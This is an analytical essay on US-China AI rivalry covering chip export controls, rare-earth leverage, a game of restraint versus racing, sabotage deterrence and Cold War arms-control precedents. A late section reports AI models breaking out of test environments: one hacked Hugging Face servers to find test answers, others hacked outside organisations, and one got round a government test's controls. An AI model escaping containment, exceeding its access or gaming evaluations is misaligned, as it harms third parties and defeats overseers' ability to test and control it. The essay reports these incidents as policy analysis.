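The United States and China are both part of the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia designs the H200 in California with American software, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with ASML's Dutch lithography machines, which use German mirrors and light sources from San Diego. The memory comes mostly from South Korea.

China is strongest at the start of the supply chain, in raw materials. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025. Gallium and germanium are used in satellites, weapons and certain semiconductors. China also refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for electric motors, missiles and factory machinery.

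| Part of the chain | Main suppliers | Who could cut off whom |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | United States | Washington restricts China's access |
| Advanced lithography | Netherlands, with German and American parts | The Dutch government withholds the best machines from China |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | The United States and China would both suffer from a stoppage |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and the United States | Washington restricts sales to China |
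| Gallium, germanium and rare earths | China | Beijing can cut off the United States and its allies |
| Researchers | China trains many who work in America | Each country would lose talent from a break |
| Customers | Both countries | American chip firms would lose sales, Chinese AI firms would lose hardware |

American AI laboratories depend on researchers educated in China. In 2022, more than a third of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees there. Their return to China would hurt American laboratories and benefit China.

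CoCom's export controls kept the Soviet Union out of a Western computer industry it had never been part of, and Soviet engineers copied IBM machines instead. Chinese companies, by contrast, built their AI businesses on Nvidia's chips and software, so today's controls take away access they already had.

### Chip licences and rented compute

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and a rule in January 2026 set the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and a third party in the United States had to test the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026)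 reports that officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December and May. Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits to the draft conditions.

Few of the Nvidia H200 chips that the US approved for export to China arrived. In July the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing was also issuing its own import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but by then Chinese-made chips were already taking over the home market. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports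 that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

Bessent says orders are weak because China wants to build its own chips. That is the government's policy, but Chinese companies appear to want far more American hardware than they are getting. UA.News' *Hong Kong holds about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips for China* reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market in late October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Sen says in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than $35 billion worth of a weaker Nvidia card that export rules allow. Beijing seems willing to accept a chip shortage now to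 keep its companies from relying on a supplier that Washington controls.

Many of these companies had been renting computing time on advanced chips they could not buy. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary published by The National Law Review, explains how. An American rule of October 2023 banned exporting advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for" a Chinese company, but it did not say whether renting out computing time counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and customers in China used the chips remotely.

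The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close that route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also applies to chips already installed, and suppliers are expected to check who owns the data centre's customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold equals the full computing power of about 750 H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that shops and social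 media use to recommend products and posts.

### Three theories of interdependence

One long-standing theory holds that trade gives governments more reason to settle their quarrels, because they stand to lose customers, jobs and supplies in a conflict. Norman Angell popularised the argument shortly before the First World War, in which Britain and Germany fought each other despite their heavy trade. For AI, the theory predicts that Washington and Beijing will avoid measures that would wreck each other's industries and will make some concessions on AI to protect the rest of their trade.

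The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that governments care less about present trade than about the trade they expect to have later. A dependent country has good reason to keep the peace if it expects its supplies to continue, but it may fight while it still can if it expects to lose them. His examples include Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after Washington cut off its oil. On this theory, what matters for AI is whether Beijing expects to be able to buy advanced chips in five years. A believable promise of access would make it more cooperative, while steadily tighter restrictions would make it more willing to take risks, perhaps even over Taiwan.

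Global networks often run through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can cut off its rivals or watch what they are doing. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. Control of a hub matters more than the volume of trade, so a country with a small share of world trade can still stop a factory on another continent. If they are right, the US and Chinese governments will use chips and minerals against each other, and each use will push the victim to find another supplier.

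### The rare-earth and chip disputes

In April 2025, after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145 percent, and in May Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it had run short of magnets. The two governments cut their tariffs that month, then quarrelled again when Washington blocked sales of chip-design software to China. In the autumn the United States extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of firms already on it. China responded with rules that would have covered foreign products containing even traces of its rare earths. Trump and Xi suspended both measures for a year when they met in South Korea on 30 October.

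The truce has lasted, but through short extensions. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China extended it on 9 November 2026, a day before it was due to expire. Less than a week later, Washington announced the rule on rented compute. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, this time until 27 January, according to The Straits Times. China had imposed that ban in December 2024 in response to American chip controls.

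Despite their heavy trade, the two governments started a trade war, but its cost made them back down twice in 2025. The theory that trade restrains conflict also fits Beijing's mild response to the new rule. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop the spiral of export controls and should hold off on restricting rare earths. Beijing may only be waiting, though. Its pauses expire in January, and the data centres have until mid-February to get licences, so it can still retaliate before the rule takes full effect.

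Copeland's theory explains the chips in Hong Kong well. A government that trusted the supply would have let in every H200 it could get, at least until Chinese factories could make something as good. Beijing has instead acted as if it expects to be cut off. But ordinary protectionism would look much the same, since keeping foreign chips out also helps Chinese chipmakers. So far, China's low expectations of future trade have led it to build factories rather than take military risks.

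Farrell and Newman's account fits the disputes best because each government chose a product that the other could not easily replace, even where the sums were small. It also helps explain why the United States backed down despite having the larger economy. Chinese controls on minerals helped push Washington to retreat from its tariffs in 2025, and Washington then loosened its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip. The minerals were probably not the only reason for the H200 decision, because Nvidia had lobbied for months for permission to sell the chip.

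Their prediction that the victims will find other suppliers is coming true on both sides. American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025, and other countries replaced roughly two-thirds of that, according to McKinsey figures in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026). The replacements cost more, with laptops from Southeast Asia, for example, averaging 20 percent more than Chinese ones. A study of the 2018–19 trade war, also described by Mint, found that American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. Companies that have spent that time and money are unlikely to return to Chinese suppliers because of a two-month truce.

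### Chip supply as a way to enforce an agreement

Economic dependence could give a US-China agreement on AI an effective penalty short of rearmament, which US-Soviet agreements lacked. If the Soviet Union broke a missile treaty, the United States could complain, leave the treaty or build more missiles. It could also withhold grain, but the Soviet Union could buy grain from Argentina instead. Advanced AI chips would be harder to replace, because very few companies can make them and nearly all of those companies are in countries friendly to Washington.

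In one possible bargain, the United States would let Chinese companies buy or rent a certain number of chips each year, provided that China made its developers test new models for their ability to help build biological weapons. The United States would stop the supply if China stopped the tests, and China could withhold gallium if it was denied chips without cause. Renting chips would suit this bargain better than selling them, because a data centre can cut off a customer in minutes, while the United States could not recall chips already in China. The November rule already requires licences for large rentals, and the ownership checks for those licences might also help inspectors count chips.

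For this to work, Beijing would have to believe that compliance would secure its access to chips, and the American record makes that hard. The administration made H200 exports possible in January, then restricted rented compute in November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a new law to cover it. According to The National Law Review, the bureau now holds that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split within the government.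 A Chinese official would have good reason to ask which part of the government was promising access. American buyers of Chinese minerals have a similar problem, since their access now depends on pauses of about two months.

The threat also loses its value if governments use it in every dispute. If Washington withholds chips over tariffs or soybeans, Beijing can no longer infer from a cut-off that it has broken an AI agreement. Adding unrelated demands can even end an agreement. Through the Jackson-Vanik amendment, Congress added emigration to a bargain about trade and Soviet restraint abroad, and the Soviet Union withdrew from the trade agreement.

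The controls may also make Beijing less willing to negotiate. American officials defend them as a way to keep advanced computing from the Chinese military, much as CoCom's members defended theirs. But companies train the leading AI models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so a threshold of 750 will also catch much ordinary business. Chinese leaders may see this as an attempt to hold back the whole economy. Under President Biden, Beijing had already made lifting the controls a condition for talks on AI. The Cold War record suggests that an embargo need not rule out agreement, but CoCom did not stop Moscow from building the missiles it was negotiating about, whereas Washington would be restricting the hardware that AI runs on while negotiating with Beijing about AI.

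Chip supply will probably become a weaker tool over time, as even Dodge and Hochberg expect. Beijing is trying to speed this up by steering its companies towards Chinese chips, and each new American restriction gives it another reason to do so. The United States is likewise looking for other sources of minerals to reduce its dependence on China. Negotiators who wanted to use chip supply to enforce an AI agreement would therefore do better to start soon, and they would need another means of enforcement by the time China could supply itself.

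## Whether both governments fear the same AI dangers

Access to chips could help enforce an AI agreement, but both governments would first have to want one. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted their early nuclear agreements mainly because they feared the same war. American and Chinese leaders' fears about AI are less clear. Officials in both countries have warned about AI and also dismissed other people's warnings, sometimes within days.

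### The missile crisis as a cause of restraint

The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev partly because they were losing control of events. On 27 October 1962, Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Neither leader wanted a war, but each could see how they might start one by accident.

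The test ban is the best evidence that this fear changed policy. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a treaty against all nuclear tests except those underground, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a very similar proposal, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks. By then both superpowers had completed large rounds of atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev's quarrel with Mao had given him more reason to deal with Washington. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably contributed too, especially as Washington and Moscow also set up the hotline in the summer of 1963.

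The Cuban missile crisis did not lead either superpower to limit its missiles. Soviet leaders had backed down from a weaker position and were determined not to do so again. Their arsenal grew from a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 to more than a thousand by the end of the decade. The same crisis that led to restraint on dangers both sides faced together therefore also sped up competition where one side felt exposed.

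A shared interest in restraint could also develop more slowly. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that both would gain from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would mean.

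### Dangers to both countries and dangers to one

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser, lists several AI dangers that would threaten both countries. They include misuse by terrorists, accidental war, loss of control, and a market crash set off by automated trading. He notes that arms control has mostly dealt with threats between states, so it offers less guidance on terrorists or on AI that escapes control.

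A rival's lead in AI threatens only the country that is behind. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Washington shares his concern if he is worried about criminals getting hold of such models, but it may see an advantage if he is worried about American intelligence agencies using them.

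A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to slow down and to want its rival to do the same, while one that fears falling behind has a reason to speed up. The same model can cause both fears. This was much less true of missiles, because an American missile threatened Moscow but was not going to act on its own.

Even if both governments share a fear, that may not be enough to contain third parties. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warn that viewing AI through the US-Soviet rivalry can oversimplify the world and leave out everyone else. An attacker might live in a third country and use a model that anyone can download.

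### What Chinese officials say

The strongest official Chinese statement on the subject appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post on LessWrong. *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version on 27 November that kept the warning, so its inclusion was probably deliberate.

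On the other two routes to catastrophe, the essay describes criminals using AI to attack water and power systems in several cities during 2026, and warns that a military algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. It says no country can handle such risks alone.

But *Qiushi* spends far more space on poor countries' lack of access to AI and on the failings of international institutions. It says export controls and exclusive clubs created by "certain countries" have destroyed the trust needed to cooperate on military AI or assess risks jointly. It proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperation on these subjects might build trust, but it would not make a powerful model easier to control.

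CNA traces the warning to an AI safety framework that China's cyberspace regulator oversaw in September 2024. The framework said nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and competing with humans for control. A second version, a year later, added that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the third version, released in September 2026, warns that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend that could take it beyond human control.

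Other officials are more dismissive, at least when the warnings come from America. When the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering". The state newspaper China Daily called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times, another state paper, saw a "Cold War playbook". Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ in how they describe and rank them. According to CNA, Chinese policymakers mostly think that standards, regulation and state oversight can keep AI under control.

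That confidence may come from the Party's idea of itself. In The Ideas Letter, the China scholar Nicholas Bequelin argues that the Party sees AI as a tool rather than an uncontrollable force. Because the Party claims to lead everything in China, it would have to answer for what AI does there. On this view, Chinese leaders have good reason to fear a disobedient AI system, but they might find it hard to admit that the state could fail to control one.

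### What China has done

A government can express concern about AI without giving anything up, so decisions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of what it fears. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules, which is evidence that Beijing will delay a product even in an important industry. But the rules dealt largely with what chatbots could say, including about politics, and they delayed the release of models rather than the building of more powerful ones.

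New rules on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, are more relevant. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to improve how they detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Tse says would be the first in the world. How much either measure burdens Chinese companies will depend on how strictly officials enforce it. Beijing is also pushing AI into every industry, which suggests that it fears slow growth at least as much as losing control of agents.

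Rendall and colleagues conclude from China's public conduct that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". There are at least three possible reasons: Chinese leaders may think superintelligence is too dangerous, may not believe it is coming, or may lack the chips. A government that holds back out of fear would welcome an agreement on limits, but one that holds back out of disbelief might start racing as soon as it changes its mind. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

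Sceptics such as Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to exploit any agreement, think Beijing talks of cooperation on AI safety in order to build institutions in which it sets the rules. The *Qiushi* essay partly supports this view, since it uses the dangers of AI to argue against American export controls. But Beijing also tells Chinese developers to stop their agents from escaping control, and it has no need to impress foreign negotiators with domestic rules. These rules suggest that the fear is partly genuine, though we cannot infer from them whether Beijing would accept a limit on its own most powerful models.

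The sceptics' argument closely resembles China Daily's. Each side assumes that the other's call for caution is a plan to win. Moscow similarly took the Baruch Plan for an attempt to lock in the American lead in nuclear weapons.

### What American officials say and do

President Trump made his clearest recent statement in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after the *Qiushi* essay. News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as calling AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. He did not say what those elements were. He also said the United States would not allow any "globalist regulation" to control or stifle the technology, which seems to rule out most international limits, though perhaps not a deal between two presidents.

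In September, Trump had already played down calls for a slowdown. According to a New York Times headline that Rendall and colleagues cite, he said a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI. Vice President J.D. Vance had opened a speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more specific. His account of the November understanding on keeping people involved in major military operations is the best sign that the administration fears an accidental war. The administration also wanted the incident channel that was announced in September, which Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore, describes as an American proposal. Neither the understanding nor the channel requires an American company to slow down or change a model.

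Some of the administration's early decisions suggest the opposite. In early 2025 its cost-cutting department set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees. Most of the government's AI specialists, including those who worked on safety, were in that group. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the administration cares whether a superintelligent system would do what people want.

Other American politicians are more worried. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A column in the Hong Kong newspaper am730 describes a bipartisan bill that would require an emergency stop on the most expensive models and let federal agencies shut them down. Neither proposal is government policy, though a Chinese official could take them as signs of American fear.

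The two governments' fears seem to overlap most on accidental war. Both also say they worry about misuse. Chinese documents are now more explicit about loss of control than anything Trump or Bessent has said, contrary to what many Americans assume. Neither government has yet given up much out of fear of losing control of AI.

### A game of restraint and racing

A simple game can illustrate how much fear an agreement would need. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The numbers are invented and stand for how much each state values an outcome:

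- If both restrain, each gets 3.
- If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.
- If both race, each gets 1.
- If anyone races, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both states with -10 instead.

Suppose one state expects the other to show restraint. Restraint is then worth 3, while racing is worth 4 if it goes well and -10 if it goes badly. If p is the probability that racing goes badly, its expected value is 4(1 - p) - 10p, or 4 - 14p. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p exceeds 1/14, or about 7 percent.

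If the state expects its rival to race, restraint is worth -10p and racing is worth 1 - 11p, which is higher unless catastrophe is certain. A restrained state would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well race.

| Average value to one state | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| It restrains and the other races | -0.5 | -1 | -2 |
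| Both race | 0.45 | -0.1 | -1.2 |
| Confidence it needs in the other's restraint | No level is enough | 69% | 31% |

Below the 7 percent threshold, each state races no matter what it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back. Above it, racing and holding back are both stable outcomes, because neither state gains by switching alone, and which outcome they reach depends on trust between them.

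The game can also be used to calculate how much a state must trust its rival for restraint to be worthwhile. If a state thinks the other will show restraint with probability q, its own restraint is worth 3q - 10p(1 - q) on average, and racing is worth (4 - 14p)q + (1 - 11p)(1 - q). The two are equal when q = (1 - p)/(13p). At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a state needs to be about 69 percent confident that its rival will show restraint, and at 20 percent, about 31 percent confident. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton estimated in 2025 that the chance of losing control of AI completely was 10 to 20 percent, and *Qiushi*'s website repeated his estimate in a July 2026 commentary.

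Losing trade would make racing less attractive. If it cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3.5, the threshold would fall from 7 percent to about 4 percent. At a 10 percent risk, the confidence needed would drop from 69 percent to about 51 percent.

Avoiding a race requires both governments to be worried enough to hold back. If Washington puts the risk at 10 percent and Beijing at 5, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington, expecting this, will race too. The less worried government decides the result, so it matters whether Chinese warnings are sincere and what Trump means by "bad elements".

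The model is heavily simplified. Nobody knows p, and governments can't value a catastrophe or a lead as precisely as the model does. The game is played once, whereas real rivals can watch each other, restrain themselves gradually and retaliate later. The model treats each country as one player, although private companies do most of the racing. It also assumes that restraint removes the danger entirely and that two racers are no more dangerous than one.

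That last assumption is probably wrong, since competition encourages both sides to neglect safety. If a second racer raised the risk from 10 percent to more than about 18 percent, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Hatz summarises a more detailed model of a technology race by Stafford and colleagues, who found that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous and that safety spending can sometimes increase the risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner.

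### Deterrence by sabotage

One well-known proposal wouldn't require both governments to fear AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could use superintelligence to dominate it. The state might start with spying, then secretly spoil a training run, and attack data centres if nothing else worked. Since each state knows the other could do this, each should be deterred from trying to dominate the other.

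In the game above, sabotage would reduce a lone racer's expected gain, much as lost trade does. Fear of a rival's lead would then support restraint instead of undermining it. This is appealing because that fear is the easiest to find in both governments.

RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) proposes a one-sided version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to enforce a US-China agreement. It says data centres use so much power that the United States could find any that broke the rules and threaten them with cyberattacks. Beijing might see a threat that only Washington could make as the dominance MAIM is supposed to prevent.

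Critics doubt that the threats would work or be believed (see, for example, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they will not take serious risks to stop it. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, and a training run looks harmless from the outside.

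MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack knows it and can retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a government has to strike before the danger arrives, relying on its spies' guesses about a rival's progress. It may lose the ability to act if it waits too long, but if it acts too early, it has attacked a nuclear power over a false alarm. Because AI gains ability gradually, each government would also have to guess how much progress the other will tolerate. Each would have good reason to hide, spread out or fortify its computers, which would make deterrence and inspection harder.

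Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack, because a government that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might accept the risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba. So the threat of attack could be weakest in ordinary times, when it might discourage a race without doing much harm, and strongest in an emergency. Hatz also covers Baum and colleagues, who suggest threatening to retaliate against attacks on AI infrastructure. That would protect the data centres that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work.

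Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that if deterrence fails, officials in a race would accept a large risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and call taking such a risk "global Russian roulette".

### Whether agreement needs a crisis first

The Cold War record suggests that agreements do not always need a crisis. The superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention and the ABM Treaty without a comparable scare just beforehand. A crisis seems to matter most when governments already have a proposal but lack the will to accept it, as with the test ban.

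A disaster in one country can also lead rivals to cooperate. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe before the Soviet government admitted what had happened. By September governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to report such accidents quickly, and both superpowers signed it. Chernobyl may be a better precedent for AI than the Cuban missile crisis because it was an accident rather than a confrontation.

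There were also accidents with AI in July 2026. OpenAI had relaxed the safety restrictions on two of its models to test how well they could find and exploit software flaws. The models were not supposed to have direct access to the internet, but they broke out of the test environment, guessed that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and hacked into its servers. The commentary on *Qiushi*'s website compares the models to a student who bursts out of an exam and searches the teacher's desk for the answers.

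Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). CNA reports that in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got round the controls of a British government test.

These events made the danger more believable. In September a senior Chinese regulator, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance over models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious, finding early signs of the relevant abilities but not at a level that would let AI escape human control.

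The accidents have had a much smaller political effect than the Cuban crisis did. Lianhe Zaobao reports that more than 20 countries and regions issued a joint statement on AI safety without the United States or China. The American proposal on incident notices came after the accidents and was probably prompted partly by them. But Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, told a forum in Singapore that nobody yet knows how serious an incident must be before one government has to tell the other.

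One reason is that the damage was limited and no head of government had to fear for his capital. Another is that each side could treat the accidents as somebody else's problem. *Qiushi*'s website called the OpenAI incident an example of what happens when the United States neglects safety. According to The Korea Times, Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face such risks, and said developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". If other Chinese executives agree with him, the accidents could encourage the race.

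The false intelligence report of spring 2026 was closer to a missile crisis, and by November the two governments had reached their understanding on major military operations. Nobody has shown that the near miss caused it, but the sequence resembles that of 1962 and 1963, when the superpowers dealt first with the danger that had just frightened them. An AI crisis might also lead governments to deal first with the danger it exposed. A near war would help most with rules for military AI, while agreement on loss of control might have to wait for an accident that hurt both countries and that neither could blame on the other.

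## Whether the weaker side must catch up before it will bargain

Two governments can fear the same danger and still disagree about limits, because a limit that suits the stronger side may keep the other behind permanently. Ferguson says the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up with the United States. If weaker powers always behave this way, China will not accept limits on AI until its models match America's, and by then both countries might have built the systems they wanted to prevent.

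### Warheads and agreements, 1946 to 1972

The American totals below come from declassified government records, while the Soviet ones are outside researchers' estimates.

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio | What the two governments agreed or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | – | Moscow refused the Baruch Plan, and Washington refused the Soviet alternative |
| 1963 | 28,100 | 4,200 | 6.7 to 1 | They agreed on the hotline and the partial test ban |
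| 1968 | 29,600 | 9,400 | 3.1 to 1 | They signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to hold talks on missiles |
| 1972 | 26,500 | 14,500 | 1.8 to 1 | They signed the ABM Treaty and SALT I |

Ferguson's claim fits the history of missile limits. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed freezing long-range missiles and bombers at their existing numbers. The Soviet Union, which had far fewer, turned him down. In 1967 he tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, but failed. Moscow agreed to talks only in 1968, when it was adding missiles quickly and the United States had stopped.

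Even in 1972 the superpowers were equal only by some measures, and each government could tell its generals that it was ahead in something. The United States had nearly twice as many warheads, but the Soviet Union had about 2,360 missile launchers on land and at sea, including those under construction, compared with 1,710 American ones.

The Soviet Union accepted the hotline and the test ban in 1963 while it was far behind, so the weaker side doesn't always have to catch up before it will bargain. The United States now has about six times as many usable warheads as China, close to its advantage over the Soviet Union in 1963. China's nuclear weakness is thus no reason to expect it to refuse a hotline or a ban on some dangerous activity. If anything, China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was, since in 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United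 States from Soviet soil.

But the agreements of 1963 did little to constrain the Soviet Union, which could go on testing underground and building missiles. Its arsenal more than tripled over the next nine years. The record suggests that a weaker power will sign an agreement that leaves it free to catch up and will resist one that does not. Rules on reporting AI incidents would leave the weaker side free to catch up, while a cap on the computing power used to train new models would resemble the freeze that Moscow rejected in 1964.

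### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up the atomic bomb while it was still the only country that had one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to wartime warnings about an arms race. In September 1944, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing scientific information and letting an international body inspect every country's work.

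By March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, had a detailed plan, written largely by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread those plants among several countries, so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, but could keep making bombs until the authority existed. According to a history of the plan by Los Alamos National Laboratory, which built the first bombs, enforcement relied on openness and cooperation more than on punishment.

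Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, made it much harsher. Under his version, no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself in atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly an atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington would learn Soviet secrets before giving up much of its own and could then walk away.

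Soviet leaders had good reason to think the Baruch Plan would make the American lead permanent. It would have stopped the Soviet bomb programme at once, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Even after giving them up, Americans would have known how to build more. Most UN members at the time also sided with the United States, so without its veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any dispute over compliance.

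The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse, with every country destroying its atomic weapons within three months, punishing its own violators, and keeping its veto. Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

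Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks on international control of the bomb would probably have failed anyway, because the two governments mistrusted each other, were quarrelling around the world, and by mid-1946 were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that unequal powers cannot agree. Zaidi and Dafoe also find it encouraging that influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, came to support the idea after finding that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets. But support for international control was thin and sometimes cynical, and secrecy made it harder to think the policy through.

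According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues draw the narrower lesson that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Some American proposals for AI give China reason to suspect this aim. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic urged policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. A Chinese official who read that might see any American offer to freeze AI development as another Baruch Plan, especially if the first step was listing China's data centres.

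### Vulnerability without parity

According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. Warhead totals partly support this explanation, since the Soviet Union signed in 1968 with about a third as many warheads as the United States. It did not need equal numbers to sign, and being able to retaliate may have been enough.

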